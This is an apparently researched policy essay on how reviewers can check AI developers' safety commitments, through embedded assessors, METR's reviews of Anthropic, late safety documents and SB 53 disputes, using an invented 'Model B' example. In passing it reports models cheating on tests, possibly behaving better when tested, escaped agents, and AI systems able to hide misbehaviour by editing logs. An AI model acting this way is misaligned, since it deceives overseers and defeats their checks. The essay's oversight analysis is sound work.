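No test of Model B can show whether its weights are secure. How much this matters depends on why the model passed. If testers find that it can't help build a biological weapon even with its safeguards removed, stealing it would give a thief little help with building one, and the reviewer can reasonably leave the March logs to the auditor. If Model B can help and only its safeguards prevent it, a thief could remove them. The reviewer then needs to know who could copy the weights before deciding on the release, because a fine in 2027 would come too late to help.

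## The case for assessors who stay inside the company

An assessor who had worked inside the company since January could tell the reviewer on 1 October who had been able to copy the weights, using evidence only days or weeks old. Embedded assessors already have a desk, a login and an agreed scope, so they can check whether the company is keeping each promise as the work happens, instead of waiting for a half-year to end and reconstructing it from records.

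In the invented audit, agreeing on scope and arranging access took 42 of the 138 days. An embedded assessor would do this once instead of twice a year. Evidence also disappears while a company waits for its auditor. An assessor who began fieldwork on 12 August would have asked about the missing March logs five months late. Someone reading the logs every day would have seen the gap by 10 March. At that point the engineers could still remember why the logging had stopped and might have had a backup.

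Suppose an assessor checks a company in periods of *T* days and reports *r* days after each period ends. When a reviewer has to decide, the latest verified day is between *r* and *r* + *T* days ago. The two weeks in the last row below are invented.

| Schedule | *T* | *r* | Age of the latest verified day | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly audit, as in the example | 182 | 138 | 138–320 days | 229 days |
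| The same, with scope and access agreed early | 182 | 96 | 96–278 days | 187 days |
| Quarterly rapid review | 91 | 42 | 42–133 days | 88 days |
| Monthly report by an embedded assessor | 30 | 14 | 14–44 days | 29 days |

If a company releases a model every 80 days, a reviewer never learns anything from half-yearly audits about the company's conduct since the previous release. Monthly reports always cover at least the first five weeks of that period, so the reviewer rarely has to choose between delaying the next model and guessing whether the company has kept its commitments.

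### Checking things as fast as they change

Not everything needs a monthly check. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day, such as a deployed model's settings. For the invented developer, the schedule might look like this:

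| Promise | When the assessor checks it | What cancels the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model weights | Software compares the copying logs with the approved list every day; the assessor tests the defences every quarter | The weights move to new servers, or logging stops |
| Test before staff use | Whenever a new version reaches staff | Another new version |
| Report incidents within 15 days | After each deadline, with a yearly check of how the company detects incidents | The detection system changes, or an outsider finds an incident the company missed |

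The last column applies their idea that a finding should lapse when one of its assumptions fails. A certificate issued on 20 September might state that only approved staff can copy the weights, as long as the weights stay on the same servers. If the company moves them on 25 September, the certificate lapses that day and the commitment is open again. On 1 October the reviewer would know to ask the assessor to recheck who can copy the weights.

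An assessor who works inside the company could see model weights being moved as it happens, while a firm that visits twice a year might find out months later. But daily monitoring depends on accurate records, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour. If the company's AI agents can edit the copying logs, a clean log proves little, so the assessor should first find out who and what can change them.

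In January, Brundage and colleagues judged that their two highest levels of assurance, which involve continuing access, were not yet feasible. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now do embedded work and so have a stake in the idea.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions of some sensitive material.

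A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell readers what it could not examine.

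In September, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge, though he thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which is how OpenAI presents it. Altman's pledge was a safety commitment, and outsiders could check it within days because OpenAI published the terms of the pilot.

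Neither company appears to have given its assessors the power to delay a release. The assessors can warn a board or the public, but someone else has to act on the warning.

### Who is checking past promises

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, saying their role would be "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that they can verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". Anthropic has therefore accepted the idea in principle.

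The work announced so far is different. Accenture, a consulting company, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. METR's main study inside Anthropic examined how fast the company is improving its models. At OpenAI, Apollo is looking for dangerous behaviour in training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests. That review could show that a test is weak, but not whether staff ran it on time. OpenAI describes the overall subject as "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems".

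As announced, none of these projects is meant to check whether either company kept a promise it made last year. Someone would have to add that check to the scope, but it would take little extra work, because an assessor who can already open the test results can also read the dates on them.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of what close access produces. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not to audit commitments. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced the new access in October, so the assessment is only an approximate test of the current arrangement.

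METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, just over 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing data, employee surveys and test scores for released and unreleased models, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports.

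Anthropic could refuse individual requests for access, although Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR received more than it had expected. METR didn't try out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

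| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

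METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR sensibly gave these estimates little weight, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

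In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, partly because its models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests. In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

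The public statement may still have been true. It compared the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with an earlier period. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would make the research about 1.8 times as fast, which is still below two. But METR found that the company's public wording had hidden how close the estimate was to two, and nobody outside could have discovered that without the private report.

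On the same day, METR published a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Companies promise extra safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. If a July model had crossed one of these, a promise could have come due without anyone outside the company knowing.

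That finding came 113 days after 15 July. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, and METR had published a summary of its pre-release tests of Opus 5.5. The assessment of research speed was much more current, appearing seven days after the team finished work. Assessors with close access can write up their findings very quickly, but a difficult question may still take months to investigate.

Most readers could not see why METR reached its main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

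Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. For anyone hoping to verify promises this way, that is more worrying than the redactions, because readers can allow for hidden evidence, but an assessor has no finding to report if the company drops the check.

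### Whether assessors can stay independent

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded assessors to enjoy Friday drinks with the staff. He told Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that employees "become almost your friends", which makes them harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consulting firm, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

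METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

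Even so, METR criticised the August wording, questioned whether the July models were below the warning threshold and complained about the redactions. That is some evidence that it still criticises despite friendship, though nobody can count the criticisms it held back. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include both kinds of rule. Companies could also replace embedded staff every year. Some of the knowledge that makes these staff useful would be lost, but less if they overlap with their successors for a month.

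Assessors can also lose their independence by helping the company. An assessor who advises it in April on how to keep its copying logs will be judging that advice in October. The people who recommend improvements should therefore not certify the result.

An assessor's friendships within the company matter less when the promise being checked is precise. An assessor who likes the head of testing might describe a weak test as "reasonable for its purpose", but would have to falsify the record to report that a test finished on 8 August when it finished on 14 August.

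### Dependence on access

Gyges also complains that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor whose findings it dislikes. METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Publicity gives some protection. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, the press would notice, and METR showed it is willing to report smaller restrictions too when it disclosed the dropped check. But publicity protects less against a company that quietly answers requests a little more slowly each month.

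A contract could require the company to give six months' notice before ending access and to let the assessor finish any check already under way. A law could go further and give assessors a right of access that the company can't withdraw. The independent audits that Illinois will require could be a basis for this, though they will be annual and the state doesn't require assessors to stay inside the company permanently.

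### People and money

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Very few organisations could supply such a team. METR now has people or projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people 11 weeks to answer one main question. If every signatory of the White House accord wanted a team of six, together they would need 36 people who understand frontier AI and don't already work for a company that builds it.

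Checking commitments depends less on rare expertise. An accountant can compare test dates, and a security auditor who has never trained a model can check who has permission to copy a file. AI specialists could then concentrate on questions such as whether a new version differs enough to need its own tests. A team of two specialists and four ordinary auditors may therefore verify promises better than six researchers would, and be easier to hire.

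Money is a smaller obstacle for large developers. If continuing access cost $5 million a year, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on access, and Anthropic or OpenAI would spend a far smaller share. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

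The source of an evaluator's funding matters more than the amount. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to publish findings that deter customers. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, which works only as long as donors keep giving.

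Assessors also give thieves another way in. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping assessors on company premises and equipment, as Anthropic does, reduces the risk, but the copying logs should cover assessors' accounts too.

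### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity in September 2026. Cotra argued that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment that left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

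Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because rivals could copy how Anthropic sped up its research, but it is also convenient, since outsiders can't judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what it covers.

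More access may lead to more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), carried out in October, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. Two weeks later, it redacted most of the key evidence presented by a team that had seen far more.

A company can often publish evidence about whether it kept its promises without giving much away. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that tests ended on 8 August and staff first used the model on 11 August. Security evidence could help a thief, but a board can read it in full, as could a regulator with the legal power to demand it. The public and most government testers would still have to take the assessor's verdict on trust. They would have more reason to trust it if a second assessor, chosen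 by someone other than the company, read the unredacted report and publicly confirmed that the evidence supported the verdict.

Cotra also thinks that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that evaluators should focus on producing better evidence. That is a good reason not to certify a model as "safe", but an assessor can still check whether a company kept a promise with a date in it.

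### Model B with an assessor in the building

Suppose two auditors and an AI specialist had been working inside the invented company since 1 January. They would have asked about the missing logs on 10 March and finished investigating them months before Model B was ready. When staff began using Model B on 11 August, the auditors would have compared the dates that afternoon. They would also have checked the July incident on the day its deadline passed. The reviewer would then have evidence about July and August, which the half-yearly audit left out.

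If someone had copied the weights on 2 January, the daily comparison might have revealed it on 3 January instead of 317 days later. The comparison would miss a thief who avoided the logging system, so the assessor also needs to test the defences every quarter.

The reviewer could then approve Model B on 1 October without an expiry date, unless a finding had lapsed or a slow check was unfinished. If the yearly check of how the company detects incidents wasn't due until December, the reviewer could make only that part of the approval provisional.

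All this depends on the findings reaching the reviewer in time. If the company can spend 18 days correcting each finding before anyone else sees it, one made on 20 September arrives on 8 October, a week after the decision. The assessor should therefore send each draft to the reviewer and the company on the same day, and the company can send its corrections afterwards.

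## How well developers' unchecked statements have held up

Most developers have no on-site auditors, so a reviewer who grants provisional approval relies heavily on the company's own account. In the example, three executives signed an attestation on 30 September, and nobody outside the company had examined the part covering July to September. How far a reviewer can trust that part depends on how often such statements turn out to be true. The evidence is limited, and the most detailed comes from METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

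### METR accepted the conclusions more readily than the arguments

In its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, METR split Anthropic's case into separate claims, such as the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks. It rated whether it agreed with each claim and how well Anthropic had argued for it. Counting up those ratings gives this picture:

| Review | Claims rated | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Claims with a significant flaw in the reasoning |
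|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| May 2026: automated research | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

METR rejected none of the 36 claims, but it found significant flaws in the reasoning for about a fifth of the claims in its October review and more than half in the two later reviews. Timing explains part of the rise, because the October ratings are for Anthropic's final report, after several rounds of comments, while the March ratings are for an early version.

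The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's main doubt was whether Opus 4 could pursue harmful aims "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning that Anthropic's tests would catch, though METR thought this unlikely. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a note to the public version about evidence on the models' capabilities that it had shared only with METR.

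METR also asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and later asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. This is the nearest thing in the record to an interim attestation, but METR could not publish the answers, so nobody else can compare them with what came out later.

METR raised stronger objections in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). One was that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them than elsewhere. METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not searched both models' runs in the same way. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant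 objections and six minor ones.

At least one mistake probably made Anthropic's model look less safe than it was. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about the model. It also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments, which seems right for other reviewers too.

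### Evidence that did not exist on release day

The May review matters most for provisional approval because METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's report alone, it "would likely disagree" that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had also sent METR unpublished material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. This helped, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company to agree.

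Part of that evidence came from months of public use, so a reviewer deciding on 5 February, the day of release, would not have had it. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the reviewer would have had to accept it on evidence that METR later judged inadequate.

Public use is also a poor substitute for testing when the model is more capable. Three months without an incident are reassuring about a model that lacks a dangerous capability, but without testing, people would discover such a capability only after the model was in public use. A model that a company uses only internally, like Anthropic's Model 2, has no record of public use.

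The survey could not have settled the question, because its lowest answer option covered any probability below 50%. METR noted that staff could tell from the survey's title and headings that Anthropic was trying to rule the ability out, and that one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers. METR had seen summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but rechecking only the worrying answers would still tend to reduce their number.

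METR also questioned the inference that the risk is low because the model can't fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. This is the claim that METR marked "uncertain" in May.

The miscounted survey answer is a reason to be cautious about quick outside checks. In March, METR criticised how Anthropic had presented the survey, but repeated the company's mistaken claim that all five people with worrying answers had changed their minds, because it had not yet seen the details of the follow-up. It learned only during the next review that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR then expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the tools around the model.

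### The filters that were off for eleven months

The part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review, turned out to contain a much more serious error. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

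A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reading the logs would have seen anything wrong. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low.

The harm was probably small. Anthropic had a model search every message that people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

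If a reviewer had asked Anthropic's executives in February to sign a statement that the biological filters were running, they would probably have signed it in good faith, by the company's account, and it would have been false. A heavy penalty for lying would not have helped, because the executives would have believed the statement. An assessor who asked for a list of every route by which people could reach the models, and tested each with a question the filters should block, might have found the gap in an afternoon.

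Anthropic deserves credit for finding and publishing this itself. It also correctly inferred that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same inference applies to companies that have disclosed nothing similar. Outsiders can't tell whether those companies' filters have no such gaps or the companies haven't looked for them.

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes, it returned criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing all of them. Because the company built the checker and chose its task, the check is no substitute for an assessor. It does show that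 some overstatements are easy to find for anyone with access to the records.

### Documents that arrived late

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a promised document. Companies usually describe a model's tests and limits in a *model card* or *system card*, and at the White House in 2023 Google and others promised to publish such reports for major new models. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) and *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describe four cases in which documents came late or didn't clearly cover the model on offer. Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies.

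| Document | Model's release, or deadline | Document appeared | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Google had tested the model before release, and a report was "forthcoming" |
| System card for OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks after release | – |
| xAI's full safety framework | About February 2025 | August 2025 | – |
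| Model card covering Google's updated Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | Perhaps a week later, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tests of an older model applied; Google then said it had run more |

Google told *Fortune* on 2 April that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was "forthcoming", which proved true when the report came out 14 days later. Readers on 2 April could not have known whether "forthcoming" meant a day or half a year, so it is worth asking for a date when accepting such a statement.

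Google's Deep Think case is less certain but more troubling. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When asked about them, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a second request, Google said that it had run additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

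A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean the first reply was wrong. The timing and the jump in scores make this plausible but don't prove it. Google's deployment records would show which model customers were using on 12 February.

xAI's first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders. The August version contained an unusually clear promise, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Without the published limit and the published score, nobody outside xAI could have noticed the conflict, and a vaguer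 company would have avoided the embarrassment.

Missing documents now carry more risk for a company. According to the law firm O'Melveny, California's SB 53 requires a release-day report for a "substantially modified" frontier model as well as for a new one. If Deep Think was running on a new model on 12 February, Google may have had to publish a report that day. In the 2026 cases described by Nolan and Gallagher, the documents for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out with the models. More of the argument is now about whether the documents are accurate, though a few cases can't establish a trend, and the Midas Project's September complaint against OpenAI was about missing documents.

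### When a company and its critics read the promise differently

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards for models with this rating, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

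OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it conceded that it had no definitive test for this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

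Both sides broadly agree on what OpenAI did and disagree about what it had promised, so inspecting OpenAI's servers could not resolve the dispute. A reviewer would have learned nothing about it from an attestation that said "we complied with our framework." If the attestation had instead stated that the model had reached the "high" rating, that OpenAI had not applied the extra safeguards, and that it considered them unnecessary because of how it read one particular sentence, the reviewer could have objected before the release. OpenAI did disclose much of this in its safety report, but according to Gallagher, OpenAI said in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, and the admission that these might not appear to meet the required standard came on page 29.

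No court or regulator appears to have ruled on either of the Midas Project's accusations. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's escaped agents in July, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state's November lawsuit over those incidents may eventually let a judge compare a developer's safety statements with its internal records. For now, the lack of findings against companies under SB 53 is not evidence that they have complied with it.

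California's approach depends on somebody making that comparison. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. It says the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### What outsiders can score from public documents

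Researchers have also tried to score many companies at once. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made from 2023 onwards. Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of 12 safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices.

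| Study | Method | Evidence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 yes-or-no indicators for eight promises | Companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024 | Average 53%; highest OpenAI, 83%; lowest Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 weighted criteria from risk management | The frameworks themselves | Median 18%; highest Anthropic, 34%; lowest Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven experts grade 37 indicators | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

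Only the first of these studies set out to test whether companies had kept a set of promises. Two of its authors independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and worked with the rest of the team to settle differences between their scores. A company got a point if its published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. A zero could mean that the company had broken the promise, or that it had kept the promise without publishing evidence.

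That makes the scores hard to interpret where secrecy is reasonable. Companies scored lowest on model weight security. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could be at most 20.8%. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting insider threats, but others may run one without disclosing it, so the low average doesn't mean that most companies leave their weights unprotected.

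A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its commitment, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a company's statement that a programme existed without checking whether it worked. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, often because the promises were vague. If careful researchers with the same documents disagree that often, an executive could honestly sign a statement that a promise was kept even though an honest assessor might find that it wasn't. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman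 said that even a scheme that excluded many problems with the models themselves arguably complied.

Stelling and colleagues instead scored what companies had promised in writing, and they warn that practice may be better or worse than the text. Anthropic's 34% is therefore not the share of its promises that it keeps, and a company could score well by promising a great deal and doing none of it. Their results are most useful for predicting which attestations an assessor could check, since a company that has promised very little can truthfully attest to nearly anything.

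The *AI Safety Index* covers practice as well as policy. Its seven expert reviewers concluded that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They consider stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. However, they were judging general behaviour and had no internal records to compare with particular promises. Five companies answered the survey, but their answers are also unchecked statements. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which has no bearing on whether it keeps its commitments.

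None of these methods could have revealed Anthropic's missing filters. In July, the index gave Anthropic its highest grade and listed the company's classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts, though it rated those efforts inadequate overall. In August, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap. Public scores can identify companies that promise little or publish late, but not companies that leave their model weights on a poorly secured server.

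Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each promise, for example six months after making it. Anthropic now maintains a page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Each entry on such a page should make clear whether the company is meeting the commitment or still working towards it, because the difference matters to a reviewer.

### Which statements deserve trust

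The factual errors in this record were all claims of completeness. Anthropic said that none of its survey participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, and its February risk rating assumed that it had considered every important route to its models. To make such a claim truthfully, a company has to know about every case, including those that nobody recorded. A narrower claim, such as "We tested version 7 on 3 May", is easier to support because it requires only one dated file.

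Finding no incidents is also weak evidence that none occurred if a company has searched only a small part of its records. METR recommended in March that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. If a company checks a random tenth of its activity and five incidents have occurred, it has a 59% chance of missing all of them, in which case it could truthfully report that it knew of none.

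After Anthropic reported finding three security incidents in 141,006 test runs, US congressman Greg Casar sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Reviewers should ask the same questions of any company that reports a reassuringly small number of incidents.

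Almost all the claims in the invented company's attestation for Model B are claims of completeness: approved staff made *all* 212 copies of the weights, staff tested *every* version in time, and the company reported *all* four incidents. The reviewer should trust these claims less than the dates and counts of individual records, and should ask how the company would know if there were a 213th copy. If the company answers that every copy passes through one logging system, the missing logs from 9–11 March matter even more.

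In METR's three reviews, developers' conclusions about risk held up better than the reasoning behind them. This is only partly reassuring, because the models were weak enough that a poor argument could still lead to the right conclusion. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's newer models had already crossed an early warning threshold. As models approach such thresholds, reviewers should give developers less credit for earlier conclusions that proved correct.

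Statements of compliance are the hardest to use. Anyone with the records can check them when the promise specifies a number or a date, but if the promise is loosely worded, the company's lawyers and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether it was kept. Reviewers should then ignore the claim of compliance and ask what the company did.

### How little the record proves, and what would settle it

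Nobody can yet estimate how often developers' statements are false. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, but even if these were independent trials, a failure rate as high as 63% would still produce three agreements in a row one time in twenty. The reviews also covered only one company, which knew that METR would read its reports and had volunteered for the first review as practice. Companies probably write more carefully when they expect a review.

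Anthropic could also have vetoed the reviews. But in March and May, METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. The record probably isn't missing a much worse review of Anthropic. It contains nothing comparable on statements by OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI about their own commitments.

The missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. An assessor with access to several companies' records could list the specific factual statements in their past system cards, risk reports and compliance pages, then check a random sample. If all 59 statements in a sample of 59 proved true, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty of all the listed statements were false. If three were false, the share of false statements on the whole list could be as high as about 13%. Claims that something is complete would need a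 separate sample, since they seem to be false more often and take longer to check. If checking a date against a record takes a day, one person could check 59 dated statements in about twelve weeks.

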